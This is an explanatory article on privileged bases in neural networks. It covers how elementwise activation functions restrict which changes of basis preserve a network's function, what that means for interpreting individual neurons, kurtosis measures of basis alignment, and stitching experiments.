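# Privileged bases in neural networks: when activation functions and architecture make individual neurons special

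## Activation vectors, coordinates and changes of basis

A neural network computes its output by passing lists of numbers from layer to layer. To find out what a trained network has learned, researchers often pick one position in a list, collect the inputs that make the number there large, and look for what those inputs have in common. This is natural in layers whose arithmetic treats each number separately. In other layers, the network could carry the same information in entirely different numbers and still produce the same outputs. A layer whose operations single out its individual positions is said to have a privileged basis, though researchers use the term in more than one sense. The topic matters in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, because it affects whether a single unit is worth studying.

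### Vectors and axes

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers a layer produces for one input. Language models process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one vector per token. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a small open model in which the vector passed from layer to layer has 1,536 entries, and a hidden layer inside each block has 6,144.

A vector with two entries is a point in the plane, and a vector with 1,536 entries is a point in a 1,536-dimensional space, where lengths and angles follow the same formulas. The entries are coordinates, which give the point's position along each of a set of axes called a *basis*. The *standard basis* is the one in which the computer stores the numbers, so coordinate 1 is the first number in the list. A *direction* is any vector of length 1, whether or not it lies along an axis.

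Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the coordinates of the point (1, −1) without moving the point. If one new axis runs along (1, −1)/√2 and the other along (1, 1)/√2, the point lies √2 along the first and 0 along the second, so its new coordinates are (√2, 0).

Here, a *rotation* is any change of basis that preserves all lengths and angles, including reflections. It is represented by a square matrix R whose inverse is its transpose, R⁻¹ = Rᵀ. Some parts of a network also permit changes of basis that are not rotations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies changes of basis by what they preserve. Rotations preserve distances and angles. Rotations combined with uniform scaling preserve angles but not distances. Arbitrary invertible matrices can change both, but they still preserve facts such as which points lie on a common line. The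 angle between two activation vectors is therefore a fact about the network only where the network does not permit arbitrary invertible changes of basis.

### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the sentiment of a film review. Much interpretability research assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction, and that the activation vector extends further in that direction when the property is more strongly present. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", so one direction represents gender in both pairs.

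Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the assumption as a formula. The activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. A later layer can estimate one of the strengths with a dot product, multiplying the vector entry by entry with a suitable list of weights and adding the results. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats the sum and the readout as two separate assumptions, because other features in the sum can make one feature's strength hard to estimate precisely.

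The formula does not depend on the choice of axes. Under a rotation R, each direction W becomes RW, while the strengths and all dot products stay the same, provided the readout weights rotate too. A gender direction that lay along axis 7 would have nonzero entries in many positions after the rotation, but it would still represent gender.

The assumption holds for some features and fails for others. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but less than 30% on a larger one. They also list features that don't fit on a single direction. Several language models, for example, place the days of the week on a circle, which requires a plane. Whether the assumption holds can also depend on how one describes the feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout could tell black stones from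 white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but it could tell "mine" from "yours" with 99% accuracy. These exceptions matter less here than they might, because a plane, like a direction, may or may not line up with the stored axes.

### A rotation that leaves the output alone

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) illustrates the freedom to rotate hidden activations with a network of two matrices and no activation function between them. The first matrix, W₁, turns the input x into a hidden activation vector h = W₁x. The second, W₂, turns h into the output W₂h.

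Let W₁ be the identity matrix, which copies its input, and let W₂ be the row (1, 1), which adds two numbers. The input (1, −1) gives the hidden vector (1, −1) and the output 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0.

Now rotate the hidden space by 45 degrees. The matrix R has the rows (1/√2, −1/√2) and (1/√2, 1/√2), and it turns the hidden vector into

Rh = ((1 + 1)/√2, (1 − 1)/√2) = (√2, 0).

In the network this amounts to replacing the first-layer weights W₁ by RW₁. With the old output weights the result would now be √2, which is wrong. To undo the rotation, multiply the output weights by the inverse of R:

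W₂R⁻¹ = (1, 1)Rᵀ = (0, √2).

The output is then 0·√2 + √2·0 = 0, as before.

The original and rotated networks give the same output for every input (a, b). The original returns a + b. The rotated network has the hidden vector ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), and its output weights ignore the first entry and multiply the second by √2, which also gives a + b. Brown and colleagues state the general result that W₂O⁻¹OW₁ equals W₂W₁ for any rotation O, because O⁻¹ and O cancel. A *weight symmetry* is a change to the weights, like this one, that leaves the network's function exactly the same.

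In the original network, hidden coordinate 1 is the first input number, and the output depends on it. In the rotated network, it is the difference of the two inputs divided by √2, and the output does not depend on it. The two networks give the same output for every input, and nothing in their sequence of operations makes one interpretation of coordinate 1 more correct than the other. Describing the network in terms of directions avoids this ambiguity, because in both versions the output depends only on the hidden vector's component along one direction, which has coordinates (1, 1)/√2 in the original and (0, 1) after the rotation.

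The argument works only if O⁻¹ and O are adjacent, because they generally do not cancel when another operation, such as setting negative numbers to zero, comes between them.

### One pass through a transformer block

Whether they cancel in a real network depends on which operations come between its matrices. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a stack of blocks with the same layout and different weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it in terms of the *residual stream*, a running sum of vectors for each token that every block reads from and adds to. The sum starts as the token's embedding. Each block adds one vector from its attention part and then one from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). After the last block, a final matrix converts the sum into scores for the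 possible next tokens.

Before either part reads the stream, a normalization step brings the vector to a standard size. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds another. RMSNorm, common in recent models, does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square instead. Dividing a vector by its own size is nonlinear, but if the divisor is held fixed, the rest of the step is a linear map plus a constant, which the next matrix can absorb.

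Attention is the only part of the block that moves information between tokens. It consists of several *heads* that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's normalized vector by three matrices to get three shorter vectors, a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each, gives a score for that pair. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, and an output matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream.

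The MLP processes each token separately. One matrix maps the normalized vector into a wider hidden layer, an *elementwise function* is applied to each hidden coordinate, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original width. The classic elementwise function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. GELU is a smooth function with a similar shape. Each hidden unit has its own row of weights in the first matrix and its own column in the second. The row acts as a pattern detector, and the better the input matches it, the more of the column the unit adds to the residual stream.

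| Stage | Computation | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | divide h by its overall size, rescale each coordinate | nonlinear |
| Queries, keys, values | q = W_Q h, k = W_K h, v = W_V h | linear |
| Attention weights | softmax of q·k / √(head size) | nonlinear |
| Head output | W_O times the weighted average of the values | linear in the values, for given weights |
| Into the MLP's hidden layer | W_in h | linear |
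| Activation function | the same function on each coordinate | nonlinear, elementwise |
| Out of the hidden layer | W_out times the hidden vector | linear |
| Return to the stream | addition | linear |

Many current models, including *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), replace the plain MLP in this plan with a *gated linear unit*. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the layer passes one matrix's output through a smooth elementwise function, multiplies the result entry by entry with a second matrix's output, and then applies the final matrix. (The smallest model in that paper has a stream of width 1,024, sixteen heads of size 64 and 3,072 hidden units per block.) Some models also add steps inside attention. Those in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) apply RMSNorm to every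 query and key before the dot product.

Like the hidden layer in the small example, the residual stream is written to and read from through matrices. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated the residual stream of a trained language model, after changing the model's normalization so that it worked the same in any rotated basis. They multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its transpose, and the model's average prediction error barely changed from about 3.02. The MLP's hidden layer cannot be rotated this way without changing what the model computes, because its activation function acts on each coordinate separately.

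### Neurons that mix features

*Neuron* here means a coordinate of a layer that has a privileged basis, typically an MLP hidden unit. Usage varies, but Ferrando and colleagues use the term in nearly the same way, for the outputs of an elementwise function, and call all other coordinates "units" or "dimensions".

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 count by Geva and colleagues, who found about 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

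In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The overlap does little harm when few features are active at once. In a toy network, Elhage and colleagues found five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions once each feature was absent 90% of the time.

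Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable because there are more features than neurons, but finding polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the layer had room for every feature, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

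### The question

The network may fix what a single coordinate represents, or the answer may depend only on how the numbers happen to be stored. Yao and colleagues give a test for the second case: if a change of weights preserves the network's function but alters a quantity computed from the activations, that quantity is a property of the particular weights, not of the model. Hidden coordinate 1 of the two-layer network is such a quantity.

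Elhage and colleagues used the same reasoning to argue that asking whether a unit is interpretable makes sense only where the basis is privileged. They called this a minimal condition, and added that features often fail to line up with the axes even where it holds. Barez and colleagues still teach the distinction in much the same form. Where the condition holds depends on which changes of basis each part of a network permits. The effect of a privileged basis can also be tested empirically. If it draws features towards the axes, neurons in trained networks should be easier to interpret than random directions in the same layer.

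## Three meanings of "privileged basis"

The term dates from early work on reverse-engineering transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues argued in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because one can rotate it without changing the model's behaviour. They defined a privileged basis as occurring when some aspect of the architecture, such as ReLU, "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions".

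They also classified the vectors in a transformer, listing the input tokens, next-token scores, attention weights and the MLP's hidden activations as having a privileged basis, and the residual stream, queries, keys, values and the outputs of heads and MLPs as lacking one. The vectors in the first group have a privileged basis for different reasons. The MLP's hidden activations have one because of their elementwise activation function. The next-token scores have one because each coordinate belongs to one vocabulary entry, a meaning the designers fix before training starts.

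A year later, Elhage and colleagues reworded the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A basis is privileged when "something about the architecture makes the basis directions special", such as an activation function. Such an element breaks the symmetry between directions, "potentially encouraging features to align with the basis dimensions". Their example of a non-privileged basis is a word embedding. As in the two-matrix network, one can multiply the embedding by a random matrix M and the next weights by M⁻¹ without changing the output.

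The reworded 2022 definition requires only that the axes have a special role; it treats influence on features as possible but not necessary. An activation function that gave the axes this role without influencing features would therefore create a privileged basis under the 2022 definition, but not under the 2021 one.

### Three claims under one name

The literature uses "privileged basis" for at least three claims about a layer:

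- The layer's operations single out the axes, so nobody can rotate the layer freely without changing what the network computes. This is an *architecturally privileged basis*.
- The activations of the trained network treat the axes differently from random directions. This is *statistical alignment*.
- The features that a person would name lie on the axes. Elhage and colleagues call a representation *basis-aligned* if every feature direction has exactly one nonzero coordinate, and partially basis-aligned if every feature direction has only a few.

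Writers easily confuse these meanings. Caples, in a post on the forum LessWrong, describes privileged basis dimensions as dimensions that are larger or more important than expected, which is a statistical claim. Another post there, *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output*, applies the term to an effect of dropout, a training technique that sets random coordinates to zero and is normally switched off once training ends. A third, *Content based privilege transformer residual streams*, notes that a transformer should compute the same function after a rotation of its residual stream, then objects that trained models don't work that way, since Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found a privileged basis in them in 2023. But the trained model in that experiment did compute the same function after a rotation, apart from a tiny numerical error. Elhage and colleagues found that its coordinates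 had very uneven statistics, a statistical alignment that training had produced even though the architecture left the stream free to rotate.

An architecture can also privilege a basis without the activations being statistically aligned with it. In a layer with random Gaussian weights, the hidden vector has no preferred direction before the activation function, even though that function privileges the axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, compared small image networks before and after training and found clustering around the privileged directions only after training. Just after a ReLU, however, even an untrained layer is statistically aligned, because every coordinate is zero or positive and a random rotation would not preserve this. To rule out this trivial cause, Bird's main experiments had no activation function immediately before the layer under study.

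Statistical alignment does not guarantee that each axis corresponds to a nameable feature either. Suppose that a layer of 1,000 units represents "cat" by activating units 1 and 2, "car" by activating units 1 and 3, and "tree" by activating units 2 and 3. The representation is partially basis-aligned because a picture of a cat gives a vector with 998 zeros, very unlike a random direction. But each of the three active units responds to two concepts, so someone who inspected one unit at a time would find none with a single meaning.

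Real MLP neurons were similarly disappointing. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had reasons to hope they would be interpretable, since the activation function should encourage features to align with neurons, and the hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream, which should leave more room for each feature. In practice, they found it hard to form hypotheses about the neurons, except for some about 5% of the way through the model that often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) concludes more generally that the standard basis is the wrong unit for interpretability, because neurons do not correspond to individual features. The network may be using superposition, or it may have no more features than dimensions but represent them along directions outside the standard basis, as in the cat, car and tree example, which has three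 features in three dimensions.

Features can lie on the axes without an architecturally privileged basis. The two-matrix network whose first matrix copies its input stores each input number on its own axis, so if those numbers are features, the representation is basis-aligned. This alignment is specific to one set of weights, because a rotation moves the features off the axes without changing the function. Elhage and colleagues write that basis alignment requires a privileged basis, which is too strong if read literally but makes better sense as a claim about when there is reason to expect alignment.

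### Directions that need not be axes

All the definitions so far refer to basis directions, in practice those of the standard basis. Bird drops that restriction. On this account a privileged basis is a collection of directions around which an activation function, or some other function, is anisotropic, meaning that it acts differently in different directions. The usual elementwise tanh (a smooth function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1) fits the description. It takes the component of a vector along each stored axis, applies tanh to it, and adds the results back together:

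σ(x) = tanh(x·e₁)e₁ + tanh(x·e₂)e₂ + …

Here eᵢ is the unit vector along axis i. The designer can replace the eᵢ with another set of perpendicular unit vectors bᵢ and get an equally good nonlinear function, whose special directions are the bᵢ instead of the stored axes. Bird trained networks with functions of this kind, and their activations aligned with the chosen directions, not the standard basis.

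The collection need not be a basis at all. In linear algebra, a basis of the plane has exactly two vectors, and every point has one set of coordinates in it. Bird also built activation functions around three directions in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, and their equivalents in higher dimensions. Other versions had many more directions than dimensions, for example 96 directions in a space of 24. (Bird counts the positive and negative sides of an axis separately, so an ordinary elementwise tanh on 24 units has 48 privileged directions.)

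For ReLU, GELU and other common activation functions, Bird's definition and the one in *Toy Models of Superposition* identify the same axes. The definitions differ in which causes they allow. Elhage and colleagues tie the term to the architecture, while Bird also lists initialization, regularization and the optimizer as possible sources, each of which may favour its own directions and interfere with the others. Bird's broader list is useful for explaining why a trained network looks the way it does, but less useful for deciding whether one may rotate a finished network, since an optimizer no longer acts on it.

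Bird also distinguishes statistical alignment from meaning. If the activations for a whole dataset cluster around the privileged directions, this suggests but doesn't prove that single neurons represent single concepts. Testing that would require dividing the data into categories that people recognize and checking each category against individual neurons. In some of Bird's networks, the activations *anti-aligned*, clustering between the privileged directions, so they were far from random with respect to those directions despite avoiding them.

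### Axes and subspaces

An architecture can also single out groups of coordinates without singling out any coordinate within them. A *subspace*, such as a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space, is the set of all points reachable by combining some given directions.

Attention heads are the standard example. The models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* typically have twelve heads of 64 dimensions each. Implementations usually join the twelve result vectors into one list of 768 numbers and multiply it by an output matrix. The paper shows that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the output matrix and adding the twelve products. Coordinates 1 to 64 belong together because one head computed them all with the same attention weights. Coordinate 65 comes from another head, which may have attended to different words. A rotation that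 mixed coordinates 64 and 65 would combine numbers that need separate attention weights, and in general no adjustment to the neighbouring matrices could repair this. It therefore makes sense to ask what a particular head contributes. But the coordinates within a head are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream, because the output matrix can undo any rotation of that head's 64 dimensions.

In the residual stream itself, by contrast, the learned weights determine which subspace each head writes to. Each of these subspaces is only a small part of the stream, and two heads can avoid interfering with each other by writing to separate ones. Rotating the whole model rotates the subspaces with it, so they are real features of the trained network, but the architecture does not privilege them.

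### Measuring alignment with kurtosis

To decide whether a basis is architecturally privileged, one examines the operations. Statistical alignment requires a measurement, and Elhage and colleagues proposed *kurtosis* in their 2023 paper. They wanted a general measure that did not depend on a hand-picked threshold for what counts as an unusually large coordinate. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. For numbers x with mean m it is

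kurtosis = average of (x − m)⁴ / (average of (x − m)²)².

The fourth power gives great weight to values far from the mean, and the division cancels the overall scale. A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. Elhage and colleagues treat the coordinates of one token's activation vector as the sample, calculate its kurtosis, and average the results over many tokens. The test therefore compares the coordinates within a vector rather than one neuron's values across many inputs.

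If the axes are arbitrary, the kurtosis of an activation vector's coordinates should be 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution. Each feature direction should then be random with respect to the axes. A standard way to draw a random direction in n dimensions is to draw n independent Gaussian numbers and scale the resulting vector to length 1. This favours no direction because rotation doesn't change the distribution of the vectors drawn. The coordinates of a random direction therefore look like Gaussian numbers, each about 1/√n in size. An activation vector is a sum of feature directions multiplied by their strengths. Multiplying Gaussian numbers by a constant or adding independent ones gives Gaussian numbers, so the coordinates of the whole vector look Gaussian too.

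The extreme opposite is a *one-hot* vector, with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. In 1,000 dimensions its mean is 0.001. The average squared deviation is 0.000999 and the average fourth power is about 0.000996, so the kurtosis is 0.000996/0.000999², or about 998. A random rotation turns the vector to a random direction but keeps its length at 1. It now has 1,000 small coordinates, typically around 0.03, and its kurtosis is about 3, with chance variation of roughly 0.15. Averaging over many tokens reduces that variation.

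The rotation is also a control for real data. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of their trained transformer, the kurtosis fell from far above 3 to almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails were tied to the axes in which the activations were stored.

High kurtosis is not enough to determine what the axes mean. The cat vector from earlier, with two equal nonzero entries among 1,000, has a kurtosis of about 498, although none of its units has a single meaning. High kurtosis can also arise without training. If the coordinates are Gaussian before a ReLU, replacing negative numbers with zero alone raises the kurtosis to about 5.4.

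A value of 3 does not prove that the basis is unprivileged, because averaging across tokens can hide a pattern. For example, a vector with 500 entries of 1 and 500 of −1 lies as far from the axes as possible, and its kurtosis is 1. If one token in every 500 gave a one-hot vector and all the others gave vectors like this, the average would be about 3, even though no single token had a kurtosis near 3. Looking at the tokens separately would reveal the pattern.

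Elhage and colleagues describe a case that is harder to detect, in which the feature strengths are Gaussian. Each neuron corresponds to exactly one feature, and the strengths vary independently around zero with the same spread. The activations are then distributed identically in all directions, so no statistic computed from them alone could locate the neuron axes. They doubt that this case is common because they expect many features to be absent from most inputs. If each feature in this example were present only 5% of the time, with Gaussian strength when present, the kurtosis would be about 60.

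## Which changes of basis an elementwise activation allows

In the two-matrix network, every rotation cancelled against its inverse, but in an MLP an elementwise activation function σ comes between them. Let x be the vector that enters σ. If someone changes the basis before the activation with an invertible matrix A, the next layer receives σ(Ax) instead of σ(x). That layer starts with a matrix multiplication, so it can recover σ(x) only if a single matrix B satisfies

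σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

If B exists, replacing the next layer's weights W₂ by W₂B⁻¹ leaves the network's function unchanged. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) calls the set of all matrices A for which B exists the *intertwiner group* of σ. In a plain stack of layers, each hidden layer can use a different A from the group, because each change cancels before the next activation function.

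ReLU allows some changes of basis. Godfrey and colleagues give the example of a matrix A that swaps two coordinates and then doubles the second, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₂, 2x₁). Doubling a number before ReLU doubles the result, so ReLU then gives (ReLU(x₂), 2ReLU(x₁)). Applying A after ReLU instead gives the same vector, so B = A.

### A rotation that no output weights can repair

Suppose a network has two hidden units with inputs x₁ and x₂, and its output is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). We rotate the units by 45 degrees with the matrix R used earlier, whose rows are (1/√2, −1/√2) and (1/√2, 1/√2), and call the new output weights v₁ and v₂. The original output is 1 for each of the following inputs, and each input puts a condition on v₁ and v₂.

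| Input | After rotation | After ReLU | Condition for output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1/√2, 1/√2) | (1/√2, 1/√2) | (v₁ + v₂)/√2 = 1 |
| (0, 1) | (−1/√2, 1/√2) | (0, 1/√2) | v₂/√2 = 1 |
| (1, −1) | (√2, 0) | (√2, 0) | √2·v₁ = 1 |

The second row gives v₂ = √2. The first row then gives v₁ = 0, but the third requires v₁ = 1/√2. No output weights work for all three inputs, so no matrix B exists for this rotation. An output bias would not help, because the input (0, 0) must still give 0, which forces the bias to be 0.

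A graph of the output shows why. The original function changes slope along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, where one of the units switches on. The rotated units switch on along the diagonals x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂. Output weights can make a bend sharper or remove it, but they cannot move it. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes earlier work by Rolnick and Kording that, under certain conditions, recovered a ReLU network's weights from these bends, up to the order of the neurons and a positive scale for each.

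### The matrices that pass the test

Godfrey and colleagues prove that the same restriction holds for nearly every elementwise function. If σ has a slope everywhere except at finitely many points, as ReLU does, and its graph is not a straight line, then every allowed A is a permutation-and-scaling matrix. Such a matrix can reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a nonzero number, but it cannot mix them.

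The proof compares slopes. Differentiating coordinate i of both sides of the test with respect to xⱼ gives

aᵢⱼ·σ′((Ax)ᵢ) = bᵢⱼ·σ′(xⱼ),

where aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ are entries of A and B, and σ′ is the slope of σ. Row i of A must have a nonzero entry, say aᵢⱼ, because A is invertible. Hold xⱼ fixed, so that the right-hand side is a constant. If the row had a second nonzero entry aᵢₖ, changing xₖ would move (Ax)ᵢ through all the real numbers while the left-hand side stayed the same. The slope of σ would then be the same everywhere, and its graph would be a straight line after all. So each row of A has exactly one nonzero entry. These entries must fall in different columns, or A would not be invertible.

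The proof relies on σ acting elementwise, because nonlinearity alone does not single out any axes. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) defines isotropic activation functions as those that commute with rotations. One nonlinear example keeps a vector's direction and replaces its length r with tanh(r). Rotating the vector before or after applying this function gives the same result, so a layer that uses it permits every rotation.

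For elementwise functions, we still need to find the permitted scales, and we can do this by considering a single coordinate. A scale a is permitted if there is a number b such that σ(ax) = bσ(x) for every x. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) explains that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by such an a multiplies its output by b, and that dividing its outgoing weights by b restores the original function. Most of the table below comes from Godfrey and colleagues; the row for tanh and sine comes from Kalogeropoulos and colleagues.

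| Activation function | Allowed changes A | Matching change B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no activation function) | any invertible matrix | A |
| ReLU | reorder; multiply by positive numbers | A |
| LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a slope s between 0 and 1 | as for ReLU | A |
| Power xᵈ, with d at least 2 | reorder; multiply by any nonzero numbers | same reordering, with each multiplier raised to the power d |
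| tanh, sine | reorder; flip signs | A |
| Gaussian bump, e^(−x²/2) | reorder; flip signs | the reordering only |
| Sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 | reorder | A |
| GELU | reorder | A |

Reordering appears in every row because the activation applies the same function to every coordinate, so their order does not matter. Reorderings and sign flips are rotations in the broad sense used here, so an elementwise activation rules out only the rotations that mix coordinates.

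Scaling the input of ReLU by any positive number a scales its output by the same factor, since ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x). This equation fails for negative a because at x = −1 the left-hand side is positive and the right-hand side is zero.

For tanh, let x grow without limit in tanh(ax) = b·tanh(x). The left side approaches 1 if a is positive and −1 if it is negative, while the right side approaches b, so b is 1 or −1. Since tanh has slope 1 at x = 0, the two sides have slopes a and b there, so a = b. That leaves a = b = 1 and a = b = −1, and both work because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

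GELU(x) equals xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. Dividing the condition GELU(ax) = b·GELU(x) by x gives aΦ(ax) = bΦ(x). As x approaches 0, both Φ(ax) and Φ(x) approach 1/2, so a = b. This leaves Φ(ax) = Φ(x) for every x. Because Φ always increases, ax must equal x, so a = 1 is the only solution.

GELU looks much like ReLU, so it nearly has ReLU's freedom to rescale. Godfrey and colleagues drew x from a standard Gaussian and measured the typical gap between GELU(λx) and λGELU(x). For large λ the gap grows as about 0.127λ, roughly a fifth of the typical size of λGELU(x). Whether the symmetry is exact or approximate matters for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Some parameter-efficient methods only learn to rescale the model's hidden units, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient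 Fine-Tuning* that when one can fold such a rescaling into the preceding weights depends on the activation function.

The sigmoid row assumes that the next layer can change its weights but not its biases. If the biases can change too, one can flip the sign of a sigmoid unit by reversing the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights and adding a constant to the next layer's biases, since sigmoid(−x) = 1 − sigmoid(x). Sigmoid then has the same freedom as tanh, because its curve is a shifted and stretched tanh, but the extra freedom still doesn't allow neurons to be mixed.

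Many of these symmetries were known before 2022. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with showing that reorderings and sign flips are the only smooth changes that preserve the function of a tanh network. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives the general rule that continuous rescaling requires a positively homogeneous activation, meaning that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by a corresponding factor.

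### Recovering the axes from the symmetries

The changes of basis that ReLU allows are enough to reconstruct the axes. The positive half of each axis is a ray from the origin, and Godfrey and colleagues prove that ReLU's group of allowed changes consists of exactly the invertible matrices that permute these n rays.

They also prove a converse. Suppose someone knows the group but not the axes, and looks for a finite set of rays that every allowed change maps to itself. Each ray in the set must lie along the positive or negative side of a stored axis. A ray through (1, 1), for example, cannot belong to the set, because multiplying its first coordinate by 2, 3, 4 and so on gives rays through (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1) and infinitely many others, which the set would also have to contain. The same argument excludes every ray with two or more nonzero coordinates.

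The authors suggested that this theorem might justify studying individual neurons, and tested the idea in an experiment on the interpretability of units in image networks. The theorem concerns only which directions the operations distinguish, not features. It also doesn't carry over to GELU, whose group contains only reorderings. Every reordering leaves the ray through (1, 1, …, 1) in place, so the symmetries alone would not distinguish the axes from this diagonal. GELU's neurons are still no more arbitrary than ReLU's, because GELU permits fewer changes of basis and fixes the scale of each neuron, which ReLU leaves open.

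### Two checks on image networks

Godfrey and colleagues first checked the theory with small five-layer convolutional networks that sort images from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. A hidden unit in such a network is a *channel*, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in the image. After training a network to about 87% accuracy, they picked one layer and multiplied its weights and biases by a matrix that acted on the channels. The matrix was either a random allowed change, which combines a reordering with random positive scales, or a random rotation. They then froze the network up to and including that layer, trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data), and recorded how much accuracy the network lost.

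Over ten repetitions at each layer, the allowed changes reduced accuracy significantly less than the rotations did. The later layers can in principle undo an allowed change exactly, but they almost certainly cannot do so for a random rotation. The comparison is fairly demanding because further training gave the later layers ample opportunity to adapt to the rotated units. The experiment measures how much accuracy falls after disturbing a layer to which the rest of the network had adapted. It does not show that the original channels were meaningful, and the paper presents it as a sanity test.

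The second check tested whether the allowed changes explain how independently trained networks differ. *Stitching* connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trainable layer, with everything else frozen. If two networks differed only by allowed changes, a stitching layer restricted to such changes could join them without losing accuracy. Godfrey and colleagues stitched 32 pairs of networks, each with about 91.3% accuracy, that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They compared each stitched network's accuracy with the average accuracy of the two original networks.

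With an unrestricted linear layer, the stitched networks nearly matched their parents. When the layer could only reorder channels and scale them by positive numbers, they lost less than 10 percentage points at every activation layer except one. That is a good result for such a restricted layer, which at 512 channels has only 512 adjustable scales and a choice of ordering. Low-rank stitching did significantly worse, even though a rank-1 matrix, which passes on only one combination of the channels, has 1,023 adjustable numbers at the same width.

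The gap between restricted and unrestricted stitching nevertheless suggests that the two networks had not simply learned the same neurons in a different order. If they mixed the same features across neurons in different ways, a general linear layer could translate between them but a permutation could not. But some of the gap may come from the search for a permutation. A network with 512 channels has far too many orderings to try one by one, so the search optimized over a continuous set of matrices and rounded the result to a permutation. A better ordering may exist, so the measured losses are upper limits on the loss under the best allowed change of basis.

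The results also depended on the architecture. In ResNet20, a 20-layer network whose blocks add their output to a running sum, the losses were significantly higher, especially in later layers, and generally worst inside the blocks. The authors had predicted difficulty there because the running sum ties together the changes of basis at different layers. They also stitched vision transformers, image models built from transformer blocks, at the end of each block, where the vectors do not come directly from an activation function. Reordering and rescaling performed poorly, as the theory suggests, since nothing at that point ties the vectors to the axes.

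Researchers have since used the same group to stitch networks without training a connecting layer. One method describes each activation vector by its angles to a set of reference vectors, which removes any rotation between two networks' activations. In *Relative Representations*, García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) normalized each coordinate by its mean and spread over a batch before computing the angles, so that the comparison would also ignore separate rescalings of the neurons. This improved stitching between models for different languages.

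### Where the freedom returns

The test requires σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every vector x, but the vectors that reach a trained layer may all lie in a region where the activation function changes them very little.

Suppose the two ReLU units in the earlier example receive only nonnegative inputs. The first two conditions in the table gave the weights v₁ = 0 and v₂ = √2, and the contradiction came from the input (1, −1), which turns one unit off. Without negative inputs, these weights are correct. The second rotated unit computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which is never negative, so the output is x₁ + x₂, as in the original network.

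The same works for any number of ReLU units that are always on. ReLU passes their inputs through unchanged, so the layer is linear on the data. A rotation may make some of the inputs negative, but if the data have a limited range, one can raise the hidden biases until every unit is on again, then subtract the constant this adds to the next layer's inputs from that layer's biases. The rotated network then matches the original on all the data, but may differ on inputs outside that range.

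Some ReLU units can be linearly mixed without changing the network's output on any input. A unit in the second hidden layer receives only nonnegative numbers from the ReLUs before it, so if its incoming weights and bias are positive, it is always on. Two such units with inputs z₁ and z₂ could be replaced by units with inputs z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂. These are also always on, so the next weight matrix can be adjusted to recover z₁ and z₂.

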